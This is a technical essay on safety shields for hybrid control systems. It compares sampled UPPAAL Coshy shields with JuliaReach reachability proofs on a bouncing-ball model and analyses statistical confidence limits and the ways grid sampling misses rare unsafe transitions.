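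They used an algorithm by Le Guernic and Girard, in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems Using Support Functions* (2009). It applies to systems whose continuous motion is linear, meaning that a state x changes at the rate Ax + u, where A is a fixed matrix and u can be any value in a set U. For the ball, A makes the height change at a rate equal to the velocity, and U contains only gravity. The algorithm divides the period into steps of length τ. From a starting set X, it computes

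Y₀ = hull( X ∪ (e^(τA)X ⊕ τU ⊕ αB) ),

Yᵢ₊₁ = e^(τA)Yᵢ ⊕ τU ⊕ βB.

The matrix e^(τA) moves a state forward by one step without u. The operation ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of another, B is a ball of radius 1, and the hull is the smallest convex set that contains both parts. The set Y₀ contains every state the system can pass through during the first step, and each later set does the same for its own step. The margins α and β compensate for the error from simplifying each step. They shrink roughly with the square of τ, so halving the step cuts each margin to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps.

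To handle a bounce, the algorithm finds the parts of the tube that touch the ground, encloses them in one convex set, applies the bounce to that set and starts a new tube from the result. Each enclosure can add states that the ball cannot reach, but it never removes reachable states.

A period of 0.1 s takes 100 steps of 0.001 s. The steps have to be this short because each set covers an interval of time. In 0.002 s, a ball moving at 10 m/s travels 2 cm, which is two cells at γ = 0.01. The tube may then include cells that the ball cannot be in when the period ends, and each of these cells adds a false move to the game.

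### Nineteen minutes against 41 hours

To test the sampled shields, Brorholt and colleagues had a player choose actions at random for a million episodes while the shield corrected unsafe choices. A trained player may already have learned to avoid danger, so it would challenge the shield less. The JuliaReach shield did not need this test.

| Method | γ | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
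| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 8 | 4 min 2 s | No unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 4 | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 8 | 27 min 21 s | No unsafe run |
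| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 16 | 56 min 32 s | No unsafe run |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Step of 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | Initial state counts as unsafe |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Step of 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | Proved safe |

At γ = 0.01, sampling with n = 4 was about 130 times as fast as the successful run of JuliaReach. The researchers also report confidence intervals for the sampled shields, but these apply only to the random player.

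The first two rows show that the extra points add little computing time. With n = 2 and γ = 0.02, the shield failed to keep the ball bouncing in at least one run. Raising n to 4 took 24 seconds more, and no failure appeared in a million episodes. At γ = 0.01, going from 4 to 256 points per cell added 40 minutes for about 1.8 billion extra simulations, or 1.3 microseconds each. At that rate, the simulations account for only two or three of the 19 minutes with n = 4. Solving the game probably took most of the rest.

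JuliaReach took 41 hours at γ = 0.01 because it had to do 7.2 million calculations, one for each of the two actions in each of the grid's 3.6 million cells. Each calculation took only about 0.02 seconds on average.

JuliaReach also needed the finer grid. At γ = 0.02 it could not prove that a safe strategy exists, which Brorholt and colleagues think may be because its estimates are conservative. The sampled game had a safe strategy on that grid, even with 256 points per cell. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the sampled game could still be missing moves.

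The 2024 study of energy coordinates by Brorholt and colleagues also reports the 19 minutes, but for a grid of 520,000 cells. The original measurement was for 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells took just over two minutes with n = 4, so the change of coordinates probably made the computation at most about 100 times faster, not 900 times.

### How closely the two shields agree

Brorholt and colleagues laid the two shields over each other in a plot. They largely agree, and the one from JuliaReach is slightly stricter.

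This agreement is stronger evidence than the average accuracy. Sampling can only make a shield too permissive, and the overapproximation used for the proved shield can only make it too strict. The exact shield for the grid therefore lies between the two, provided that both methods use the same model and calculate accurately. Wherever the two shields allow the same actions, the sampled shield is correct for that grid. A run that starts in a cell that is safe under the proved shield can fail only after taking an action that the sampled shield allows and the proved shield forbids.

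The number of cells where the shields differ would therefore be an upper limit on the number of sampling errors. Brorholt and colleagues give the plot but not this number. Even a small number would not show that the sampled shield is safe.

### How far the comparison carries

The experiment used one model, one reachability algorithm and one desktop computer. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the model favours JuliaReach, because the ball's motion between jumps is linear and reachability analysis is much harder for nonlinear motion. Poor settings probably don't explain the long computation, because one of the researchers, Christian Schilling, is a JuliaReach developer.

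In other respects the ball favours sampling. A program can calculate its flight and bounce from formulas, while many other systems need a slower numerical simulation. The ball's state also has only two dimensions. With n = 4 and the speeds measured here, simulating a seven-dimensional cell would take as long as one JuliaReach calculation, though a seven-dimensional grid would have too many cells for either method.

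A method designed for the ball could probably have produced a proved shield in much less than 41 hours. The exact conditions in Brorholt's thesis cover free flight, so most of the grid needs no time steps.

Energy coordinates might help even more. The grid of 650 cells needs only 1,300 calculations, which at 0.02 seconds each would take less than half a minute. Brorholt and colleagues note that their transformation also works with set-based methods, but they tested it only with sampling. A cell in energy and velocity has curved sides in the original coordinates, so a reachability tool would have to enclose it in a simpler shape. This would add false moves, which could leave no safe strategy.

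### Faster reachability tools

Reachability tools have improved since 2023, so the 130-fold difference is a poor guide to how much computation a proved shield would need today. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that saves computation by taking long time steps while the system is far from any unsafe state. If a reachable set touches the unsafe area, the algorithm goes back one step and halves the step length. On a model with 578 variables, it proved safety in 2.6 s, compared with 688 s for JuliaReach's version of the support-function algorithm.

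This speed-up may be much smaller for the ball. On the smallest model, which has eight variables, the new algorithm was only about 3.5 times as fast. It does not yet handle jumps, and Bjørn and colleagues leave hybrid systems to future work. It saves time by being precise only near the unsafe area, and its results cannot be reused for a different safety property. But the transition relation, which records the cells an action can reach, has to be computed before the algorithm determines which of them are unsafe.

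*Verse* (2026) compares a tool of that name with JuliaReach and with CORA, another reachability tool. On one linear model, Verse was four times as fast as JuliaReach. On a nonlinear one, it took 0.63 s, compared with 297 s for CORA. Verse gains speed by enclosing the reachable states in boxes, which lose any relation between the variables, and it has to fit a new box at every jump. On a model with frequent impacts, its measure of looseness reached 1,915, compared with 2.2 for JuliaReach. The enclosures might be less loose for a shield, because the ball bounces at most once in each period. But a shield on a fine grid needs tight enclosures, as the failed JuliaReach run with the longer step shows.

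Parallel computing suits the task better, because each cell can be computed independently. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that runs on a graphics processor and tests it on 128 random starting sets. The method was about as fast as existing tools for such processors and gave much tighter sets. A grid with millions of cells could use far more parallel computation than that. Brorholt and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with a reachability tool when they introduced UPPAAL Coshy in 2025.

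There is a good case for computing the proved shield for the ball. A shield has to be computed only once for each model, before anyone uses it, and 41 hours on a desktop computer is a short time to spend on a safety-critical machine. Only the proved shield rules out failure in the model. A sampled shield can fail, as the unsafe run with n = 2 shows, and the later runs without failure do not prove that sampling more points removed every error.

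The case for sampling is stronger for larger models. With a third variable of 100 intervals, JuliaReach would need more than five months, even if each calculation took no longer than before, while sampling with n = 4 would take about two days. Unless a faster tool or a better grid made the proof feasible, the practical choice would be between a sampled shield and no shield.

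## What a run of tests without failure shows

Users of a sampled shield must judge it largely by its test record. Brorholt and colleagues call their shields "statistically safe", meaning that none of a large number of simulated runs was unsafe. They report a 99% confidence interval for the probability that a run is safe. The number of runs determines the interval's width, but the interval holds only under the test conditions, including which player chose the actions.

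### From no failures to an upper limit

If each run fails independently with the same unknown probability p, the probability that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. This probability is very small when p is large, so N runs without failure are evidence against large values of p.

UPPAAL calculates its intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method. For a confidence level of 1 − α, this method rules out every p that would make so clean a record less probable than α/2. The largest value that remains, u, satisfies

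(1 − u)^N = α/2, so u = 1 − (α/2)^(1/N).

For large N, this upper bound on the failure probability is close to ln(2/α)/N. At 99% confidence it is about 5.3/N, which is 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 runs without failure and 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ for a million.

The method uses α/2 because an interval can be wrong at either end. When no test fails, the lower end is zero, which cannot be too high, so a tester who wants only an upper limit can use α instead and get 4.6/N. At 95% confidence the same calculation gives 3/N, the "rule of three" that UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* mentions.

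The 99% means that if many people tested systems this way, at least 99% of their intervals would contain the true value. It does not mean that the shield has a 99% chance of being safe. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed the available tools in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* and found that some common methods produce intervals that contain the true value less often than stated. The textbook Wald interval, for example, is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the estimated standard deviation. After a run of tests without failure, both the estimate and its standard deviation are zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value zero and wrongly implies certainty.

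### Checking the published intervals

| Test | Clean runs | Published limit | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2023 | 1,000,000 | at least 99.9999% safe | 99.9995% |
| Other models, 2023 | 1,000,000 | at least 99.9995% safe | 99.9995% |
| Ball with UPPAAL Coshy, learned strategy | 10,000 | at most 0.00053 unsafe | 0.00053 |
| Four benchmark shields from Coshy | 10,000 | at least 99.47% safe | 99.947% |

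A million runs without failure are too few to support the ball's limit of 99.9999%. Even if the researchers rounded it up from 99.99985%, they would have needed about 3.5 million. A million such runs support a failure probability below one in a million with only 63% confidence. Either the researchers simulated more runs than they state, or the last digit is wrong.

The error in the Coshy benchmark, by contrast, understates how safe the shields are. Brorholt and colleagues give a lower limit of 99.47%, which is the limit for 1,000 runs without failure, but they state that they made 10,000. They probably left out a 9, since the correct limit is 99.947%.

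### From runs to years

The limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure probability applies to a single run of 120 s. A year of continuous play contains about 263,000 such runs, so the limit allows about 1.4 failures a year. The limit from 10,000 runs allows about 139 a year.

A million runs of 120 s amount to 3.8 years of play. After a test of any length with no failures, another period of the same length could still have up to 5.3 failures on average, at 99% confidence.

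These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a shield with a real defect can easily pass:

| True probability of failure per run | Average failures per year | Chance that 10,000 runs are clean | Chance that a million runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.6 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 0.26 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.026 | 99.9% | 90% |

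A tester would need about 139 million runs without failure, or 530 years of simulated play, to show that the chance of failure in a year is at most about 1%.

The length of a run matters just as much for other machines. Brorholt and colleagues measured the power converter's performance over 120 microseconds in their learning experiments. If the safety tests used runs of that length, a million runs cover two minutes of operation, and the interval includes failure rates as high as one every 23 seconds.

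### What the interval takes for granted

The query for the Coshy test of the ball makes some of the conditions explicit:

```
Pr[<=120;10000] (<> Ball.Stop) under shielded_efficient
```

It uses 10,000 runs to estimate the probability that the ball stops within 120 s when a particular learned strategy chooses the actions. The model defines everything else, including the starting states and the probabilities of random events.

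Coshy uses UPPAAL's simulator both to build a shield and to test it. If the model overstates how well the ball bounces, the shield will be too permissive and the test will not reveal it.

The test also depends on probabilities that a worst-case shield can ignore. In the model, the chance that five bounces in a row all fall in the worst tenth of the range is 1 in 100,000. A worn ball that always keeps just 85% of its speed would still be within the range that the 2023 shield allows for, but the test runs would include almost no play like that.

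Every run lasts 120 s and starts with the ball at rest between 7 and 10 m up. The yearly figures above therefore assume that the ball is returned to such a starting position every 120 s. In longer runs, the ball might reach combinations of height and speed that rarely or never occur in the first 120 s.

The tests also miss some failures that begin near the end of a run. Once a ball can no longer climb to 4 m, it takes at least about nine seconds to stop, even if every bounce is as bad as possible. If this happens in the last few seconds of a run, the ball is still bouncing when the run ends, so UPPAAL counts the run as safe.

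### Who plays the ball

Brorholt uses "gaps" to mean places where a sampled shield would allow a safety violation. A test finds a gap only if the player goes there and then takes the unsafe action.

The shield built for the small water tank with one supporting point per cell has such a gap near the top of the tank. A controller that turns the pump off whenever the shield permits soon brings the level below 2.7 and keeps it there. The tank then never fails, so the shield would pass any number of tests with this controller. Under the same shield, a controller that chooses at random usually makes the tank overflow within a few dozen decisions.

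Brorholt and colleagues avoided trained players for a similar reason when they tested the ball's shields in 2023, and their random player did find an unsafe run under one of them. But random play is a weak test in another way. Every hit adds energy, so the danger comes from not hitting, and a random player attempts a hit at about half of its 1,200 decisions. When the ball bounces up to 5 m, the player has eight or nine chances to hit it effectively, and a random player has at most a 1 in 256 chance of taking none of them. The ball therefore spends little time at the low energies where the shield has to intervene.

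Random play is also unlikely to produce a particular long sequence of choices. Suppose the ball reaches a gap only after one specific sequence of 30 choices, which takes three seconds. The probability of that sequence is about one in a billion. A million runs contain 1.2 billion decisions, so the sequence would occur about once in the whole test. The random player is more likely to reach the gap if many sequences lead to it. A learner that benefits from the sequence, however, can repeat it at every opportunity.

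In the Coshy example, the ball's learner may well benefit from an error in the shield, because it is penalized only for hits and not for losing the ball. Without a shield, it learned never to hit, and all 10,000 test runs were unsafe. With the shield, it learned to hit about 35 times in 120 s. If the shield had let it skip a hit that the ball needed, the learner would have avoided that hit and every later one, because a dead ball needs no hits.

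The 10,000 clean runs of the learned strategy are therefore more informative than their number alone suggests, since training rewarded the learner for exploiting any gap it found. It may still have missed one, because it too learned from a limited number of runs. Training with a large penalty for accidents instead rewards a learner for avoiding such gaps, so the researchers' objection to testing with a trained player applies in that case.

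### One strategy or all of them

A test supports a claim about one strategy σ:

the probability that a run under σ is unsafe is at most u.

Someone who wants to put any learner behind the shield needs a much stronger claim:

for every strategy σ that the shield allows, the probability that a run under σ is unsafe is at most u.

If a shield allows two actions in each of 1,000 cells, it permits at least 2^1000 strategies, and a test samples the behaviour of one. The proof for an exact transition relation covers all of these strategies, with u = 0. A similar claim for a sampled relation would require limits on the errors in individual cells.

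Some probabilistic shields do support a claim about every strategy. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps a backup strategy whose only goal is safety. At each step t, the shield lets the learner act only if the risk of taking its action and then following the backup strategy is below a limit εₜ. Otherwise, the backup strategy acts. If the limits for all steps add up to at most ε, the probability of a violation is also at most ε, however the learner behaves. The proof assumes that the shield checks the risk correctly and that the backup strategy is safe enough at the start. If the check has sampling errors, a learner could again exploit them.

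A shield can pass all its tests even if the sampling missed moves that affect it. One of the power converter's shields, built with n = 2, passed its tests, but with n = 3 on the same grid the algorithm found no safe strategy from the starting state. The sampling with n = 2 must therefore have missed moves that matter in the game. We can't tell from the tests whether the danger is real but rare or the grid was just too cautious.

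### Adjusting the settings until the tests pass

If a shield fails its test, the natural response is to add supporting points or shrink the cells and try again. This usually improves the shield, but retesting also gives a defective shield more chances to pass. Suppose every version has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run. Each version then has a 37% chance of passing a million-run test, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of three versions passes. The interval for the version that passes is calculated without accounting for the earlier attempts.

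One solution is to fix the settings, test the chosen shield once more on new runs, and accept whatever result this gives. Another is to divide α by the number of versions. The limit depends on α only through its logarithm, so this raises it only modestly, from 5.3/N to 8.3/N for 20 versions.

The 2023 tables contain 20 results without a failure. A claim about all 20 with joint 99% confidence would allow a failure probability of up to 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per run. Brorholt and colleagues also published the setting that failed, so readers can see that they did not report only the successes.

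### How many runs to make

Instead of fixing the number of runs, a tester can choose how precise the result should be. A Chernoff-type bound, which Budde and colleagues credit to Okamoto, guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − α if

N ≥ ln(2/α)/(2ε²).

The bound holds for every possible failure probability p, but it requires far more runs than necessary when failures are rare. To reach an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence, it requires about 94 billion runs without failure, while the Clopper–Pearson method requires a million. Budde and colleagues recommend against using the bound to estimate probabilities.

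Sequential methods use the results so far to determine when to stop testing. If a query gives no number of runs, UPPAAL recalculates the Clopper–Pearson interval as the runs come in and stops when it is narrow enough. With the default settings (α = ε = 0.05), it can stop after 72 runs without a failure. A shield that fails in 1% of runs would have a 48% chance of completing those 72 runs without failing. UPPAAL's documentation warns that a series of identical results can create false confidence when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

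Budde and colleagues show that this stopping rule also breaks the method's guarantee. The results determine when the test stops, so it can stop just when the results happen to give a narrow but misleading interval. For some values of p, the intervals are wrong more often than the stated level allows. The Coshy tests avoid this by fixing the number of runs at 10,000.

A tester who only needs to know whether p is acceptable can use the sequential probability ratio test, which UPPAAL 4.1.18 used for such questions, according to Reijsbergen, De Boer and colleagues, in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*. The user names an acceptable probability p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. After N runs with f failures, the test calculates

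p₁^f (1 − p₁)^(N−f) / ( p₀^f (1 − p₀)^(N−f) ),

which compares how well the two values explain the results. It stops when this ratio is large enough to reject the shield or small enough to accept it. If p lies between p₀ and p₁, either answer counts as acceptable.

Stopping early saves some computation, but with p₀ = 10⁻⁶, p₁ = 10⁻⁵ and a 1% risk of each kind of error, it still takes about 511,000 clean runs for the test to accept a shield. Each failure along the way adds about 256,000 runs.

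### Making rare failures less rare

Plain simulation spends nearly all its time on ordinary behaviour. If a rare failure has probability p per run, estimating p from N runs gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(pN). A million runs give a relative error of about 100% for a failure that happens on average once in a million runs.

Importance splitting reduces this error by dividing the path to failure into levels. For the ball, the levels could be successively lower limits on its energy, with failure as the last one. If a run cannot reach level k without passing level k − 1, the probability of failure is the product

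p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level before it).

Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards adapted this idea to statistical model checking in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*. In the Fixed Effort version, the simulator makes a set number of runs, saves the states in which runs reach the next level, and starts new runs from those states. In the ideal case, a probability of one in a million is split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 partial runs per step, the relative error is about 23%. Plain simulation would need about 18 million full runs for the same error.

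In *Importance Splitting in Uppaal*, Larsen, Legay and colleagues (2022) added the technique to the Aalborg group's tool. Two of them, Kim Guldstrand Larsen and Marius Mikučionis, later worked on Coshy, but the published Coshy tests use plain simulation.

The difficulty is choosing a score that measures how close a run is to failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency also depends strongly on where the levels lie. Energy is a plausible score for the ball, since every failure involves losing energy. But if a shield fails only from a tiny part of one cell, low energy only brings the run near that part. Entering it may remain so improbable that no partial run does, and the estimate is then zero. The copies of a run also need some randomness to separate. Under a deterministic strategy, copies of a falling ball follow the same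 path until the next bounce or random hit.

Importance sampling instead makes harmful random events more frequent in the simulation, then weights each run to correct for this. Jegourel, Larsen and colleagues (2016) also added it to UPPAAL in *Importance Sampling for Stochastic Timed Automata*. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015) point out in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* that the errors of importance sampling are harder to bound than those of importance splitting.

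Both techniques estimate the risk of one strategy more efficiently, so neither helps if that strategy avoids the gap. Falsification instead searches for failures, using optimisation or reinforcement learning. For the ball, a tester could train a player that is rewarded only when the ball dies and can choose any action the shield allows. A single success would prove the shield unsafe in the model. If the player never succeeded, that would be stronger evidence of safety than the same number of random runs without a failure. However, such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) observes.

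## How sampling misses rare unsafe transitions

A search for failures works best when near-failures guide it to real ones. Some failures have no near-failures to guide the search, and evenly spaced samples can miss them too. A single change to the small water tank can create such a failure.

### A surge in the tank

The water level must still stay in [1, 5). Turning the pump off lowers it by 0.4 before the next decision, and turning it on normally raises it by 0.7. But suppose "on" raises it by 2 when the level is in [3.4, 3.5), perhaps because a second inlet opens there. From 3.45, the water would rise to 5.45 and overflow. The exact game therefore has a move from [3, 4) to [5, 6) under "on", and its shield allows only "off" in [3, 4).

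The sampled game contains this move only if one of the n supporting points in [3, 4) falls in the slice between 3.4 and 3.5:

| n | Spacing of the points | Points in or next to the slice | Surge found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.167 | 3.333 and 3.5 | No |
| 8 | 0.143 | 3.429 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.125 | 3.375 and 3.5 | No |
| 10 | 0.111 | 3.444 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.1 | 3.4 | Yes |

With five points or fewer, the algorithm always misses the surge. It succeeds with 6, 8 and 10 points only because of where the slice happens to lie. If the slice ran from 3.3 to 3.4 instead, the algorithm would miss it with n = 6 and n = 8. The points are close enough together to hit the slice wherever it lies only when n is at least 11. In general, the algorithm is certain to find a slice of width w in a cell of width γ if γ/(n − 1) ≤ w. With n = 11, this takes 121 points per cell in two dimensions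 and 1,331 in three. The user would also have to know w to choose n this way, and a user who already knew the width of the surge would have little need for sampling to find it.

With n = 9, the sampled relation still looks accurate. If we test it as Brorholt and colleagues tested the ball's, by drawing safe states uniformly and choosing actions at random, it is right in 98.75% of cases, because the slice takes up only 0.1 of the 4 units of safe levels and only one of the two actions causes the surge. But the shield built from it allows both actions in [3, 4). At a level of 3.85, a controller may turn the pump off and then on, which takes the water to 3.45 and then to 5.45. If the slice were a tenth as wide, the accuracy would be 99.875% and the tank could still overflow.

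A jump with a single straight threshold is harder to miss. If a jump happens wherever a weighted sum of the variables passes some constant, any cell that contains a jumping state also has a jumping corner. With n ≥ 2, the algorithm tests a point at or just inside every corner. The ball's bounce has such a threshold, because a ball in free flight reaches the ground within one period if p + 0.1v is at most about 0.049. Sampling can miss the surge because its condition has two sides, and it can also miss jumps with curved conditions. Even when the algorithm finds a jump from one corner, it may not find every cell that the jump can reach.

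A guided search would also have trouble finding the surge. According to *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025), rare-event methods need a continuous measure of safety to guide the search. The obvious measure for the tank is the level after the action. Outside the slice, this level rises steadily from 3.7 to 4.7 across the cell, so it leads the search to the top of the cell and away from the surge. The paper also describes a testing method that measures coverage of the continuous variables but ignores discrete modes. By that standard, nine points cover [3, 4) well, although none of them triggers the surge.

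Within one model, some violations can be much harder for existing search tools to find than others. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares tools on a model of cars following one another. For one safety requirement, every tool with a result found a violation in all ten attempts, after an average of 3 to 396 simulations, depending on the tool. For another, only five tools have results. They found a violation in 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 of their ten attempts, and needed between about 500 and 1,400 simulations on average. These tools search over whole runs, which is harder than simulating a single period, so the numbers do not carry over to shields. Even so, three of the five tools designed to find violations missed an existing one in most of their attempts.

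### Near misses, diverging paths and hidden variables

Sampling misses some unsafe states because the system enters and leaves them between decisions. Suppose the ball must also stay below a lamp. If it rises h metres above the lamp's height, it stays too high for 2√(2h/9.81) seconds. With a decision every 0.1 s, it can therefore rise up to 1.2 cm too high and come back down before the next decision. Likewise, the satellite that Brorholt and colleagues simulate moves up to 0.1 units between decisions, so it can cut across the edge of an obstacle in that time. Adding supporting points does not help, because the algorithm checks only the state at the end of each simulation.

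A failure location can permanently record such a contact, but the sampling still has to include a path that touches the boundary. Two nearly identical paths may end differently because only one reaches the lamp. The simulator also has to detect the contact, which lasts only 0.03 s if the ball rises a millimetre too high.

Brorholt points out that the ball may pass through unsafe cells, which have no safe action, as long as it is not in one when the player makes a decision. In such a cell, the ball may be too low or too fast for a hit to save it at that moment, but it can be back in a safe cell by the player's next decision.

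Motion can also move neighbouring states further apart. In one dimension, if a period stretches a cell to ten times its width, the cell's states end up in at least ten cells, and four supporting points can find at most four of them. Smaller cells do not change this, because the motion stretches them by the same factor, but the missed cells are then closer to those that the algorithm has found.

When a system has jumps, the gap between two outcomes may not shrink at all as their starting states get closer. Broman (2017), in *Hybrid Simulation Safety*, simulates two balls rolling at equal speed towards a third, which is twice as heavy and at rest between them. The collisions lose no energy. By the usual collision formulas, if the left ball arrives first, the right ball leaves 22% faster than it came and the middle ball ends up moving left. If the right ball arrives first, the result is the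 mirror image. This holds however small the difference in arrival times is, so two nearly identical starting states can lead to widely separated cells with nothing in between.

Here several jumps happen in quick succession, and their order determines the result. A particular order may occur in only a small part of a cell, as the surge does. For the bouncing ball, it is reasonable to assume at most one bounce per period. A second bounce within 0.1 s requires a speed below 0.49 m/s after the first, and a ball on the ground already counts as dead once its speed falls to 1 m/s.

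Sampling can miss a danger completely when the danger depends on a variable left out of the grid. If the surge happened only while a neighbouring pump was running, and UPPAAL Coshy preset that pump to "off" in every simulation, even a million supporting points would not produce a surge.

### When the simulator misses the event

A well-placed supporting point does not help if the simulator misses the jump. Simulators usually advance in small steps and check after each one whether the condition for a jump is true. *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Numerical Methods* (2013) notes that this does not guarantee that every event between two steps is detected. If the condition becomes true and then false again within one step, it is false at both checks.

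*Frequency Automata* (Kim, Malik and Roop, 2025) documents a missed transition in Simulink/Stateflow, a commercial simulator that engineers use for control systems. The model is a steering wheel that turns at 0.1 radians per second until the cosine of its angle falls to −0.99, then turns back at 4 radians per second until the cosine reaches 0.99. The wheel should stay within fixed limits, but with the default solver the simulator missed the threshold crossing and the angle grew without bound.

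Tightening the error tolerance below 10⁻¹² did not help, because the wheel turns at a constant rate and the solver calculates its angle correctly whatever the step length. Kim and colleagues got the right result only by limiting the steps to 0.01 s, which made the simulation about 80 times slower. The default run took 62 steps, averaging about 0.8 s each, while the correct run took 5,000. On the fast return, the cosine stays above 0.99 for only about 0.07 s, so a default step can skip that interval entirely.

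Broman shows a bouncing ball falling through the floor in OpenModelica, an open-source simulator. The ball starts at a height of 3 and keeps 70% of its speed at each bounce. After about 30 bounces, it rises by less than 10⁻⁹, too little for the simulator to detect that it has left the ground. The simulator therefore doesn't detect the next impact either, so the ball keeps falling and no warning appears.

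The Aalborg ball counts as dead long before its bounces become that small, but a similar error elsewhere could make a failure look safe. In the 2023 model, a ball that had fallen through the floor would soon be moving too fast to count as dead.

In Broman's three-ball example, if both outer balls reach the middle one at the same moment, OpenModelica processes the collisions in the order they appear in the model's code. The middle ball then moves left and passes through the left ball. Swapping the two pieces of code makes the middle ball move right instead. Randomly chosen starting states almost never produce exactly simultaneous collisions, but evenly spaced ones easily can.

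According to UPPAAL's *Options Menu*, most releases from 4.1.3 to 4.1.26 use Euler's method with a fixed step. Version 5.0.0 and the Stratego versions use an adaptive Runge–Kutta method, which chooses its steps to keep the numerical error in the variables' values within limits that the user can set. As the steering wheel example shows, a simulator can calculate these values accurately and still miss an event. Coshy's shields and their tests both rely on UPPAAL's simulator, so both could miss the same event.

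### How one missed move spreads

In the tank with the surge, the missing move changes only one entry in the shield, because "off" is still safe in [3, 4). The effect is larger if the controller has no alternative, such as when a fault keeps the pump running while the level is between 3 and 4, so that "on" is the only action there.

In the exact game, the first round removes [3, 4), because its only action can make the tank overflow. The second round removes [4, 5), where "on" can cause an overflow and "off" can lead to [3, 4). The controller must also avoid "on" in [2, 3), since it too can lead to [3, 4). With n = 9, the algorithm misses the surge and removes nothing:

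| Cell | Exact game allows | Sampled game allows |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | "on" | "on" |
| [2, 3) | "off" | both |
| [3, 4) | nothing | "on" |
| [4, 5) | nothing | "off" |

Because sampling missed one move, two more cells look safe and the shield allows an extra action in a third. At a level of 2.75, the sampled shield allows "on", which raises the water to 3.45. The pump cannot be turned off there, so the tank overflows at the next step. The unsafe choice is made at 2.75, but checking only the moves out of that cell, [2, 3), would reveal no mistake because the algorithm found them all.

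The exact game is also stricter than necessary here. A tank that starts at 4 or above can stay safe forever, because the level never drops below 3.6 if the controller turns the pump off whenever it can. The sampled game's result that the controller can keep the tank safe when it starts in [4, 5) is therefore correct, but only because two errors cancel.

In a larger game, each round can carry a move's effect back one more decision, possibly as far as the starting state. This is how the extra moves found with n = 3 could leave the power converter without a safe strategy. The grid in that case had cells with sides of 0.05; with sides of 0.02, all three tested values of n gave a shield.

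Learning the probabilities of moves does not recover a move that sampling missed. The adaptive shields that Brorholt and colleagues introduced in 2026 learn how probable each move is, but they require a complete list of possible moves from the start. They assign a positive probability to every move on the list and zero to all others. Brorholt and colleagues consider such a list much more realistic to obtain than the exact probabilities. If the list came from sampling with n = 9, however, the surge would have a probability of zero in every model the method could learn.

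### Whether a cautious grid makes up for the errors

Brorholt and colleagues argue that the grid often absorbs small errors. This is plausible for smooth motion, because a cell that the sampling misses usually borders one that it finds, as with the thin slivers in the ball's free flight. If both cells are safe or both are unsafe, the missing move does not affect the shield. Most of the ball's cells have neighbours of the same status, so most of these omissions are harmless.

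Missing a surge between 4.4 and 4.5 would not matter either, because the shield already forbids "on" throughout [4, 5).

Sometimes the grid's excess caution corrects the error in a later round. In the example of a point circling an obstacle, the cell that contains (1, 0) has a move to one of the four unsafe cells in the centre. If the sampling missed that move, the first round would keep the cell. But other points in the cell lead to neighbouring cells that the first round removes, so the second round would remove it anyway.

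The ball's shields with 16 and 256 points per cell differed in only 88 cells, which gives some idea of how often the grid's conservatism makes up for missed moves. In the other cells, any moves that only the larger sample found made no difference to the shield. The grid's conservatism was not enough in those 88 cells, or in the shield with n = 2 that failed its test.

The argument is weakest along the edge of the safe area, where safe cells border unsafe ones and missing a rare transition can change which actions the shield allows. This is also where the shield has to intervene. A learner that hits the ball as late as possible to reduce the number of hits will often operate close to that edge.

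The grid's conservatism also can't make up for a missed transition when a jump carries the system far from the other outcomes. Without the surge, "on" takes the tank from [3, 4) to levels between 3.7 and 4.7, all of them safe. The surge takes it to at least 5.4. If the algorithm has found only moves without the surge, the shield allows "on". Narrowing the slice of states that produce the surge reduces the error in the relation, but the water still rises just as far.

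## Ways to bound or close the gaps between samples

The grid's extra caution depends on where the cell boundaries lie. Other methods calculate how much caution is needed from something known about the system, or estimate how much of a cell the samples may have missed. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) sorts the guarantees from such methods by whether they rest on statistics, continuity, or structural properties such as monotonicity. One can also keep the sampled shield and look for its errors afterwards.

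### Enlarging each outcome

Let F(s, a) be the state one period after s under action a, and let |s − t| be the largest difference between two states in any variable. Suppose that outcomes differ at most L times as much as the starting states:

|F(s, a) − F(t, a)| ≤ L · |s − t| for all s and t in the cell.

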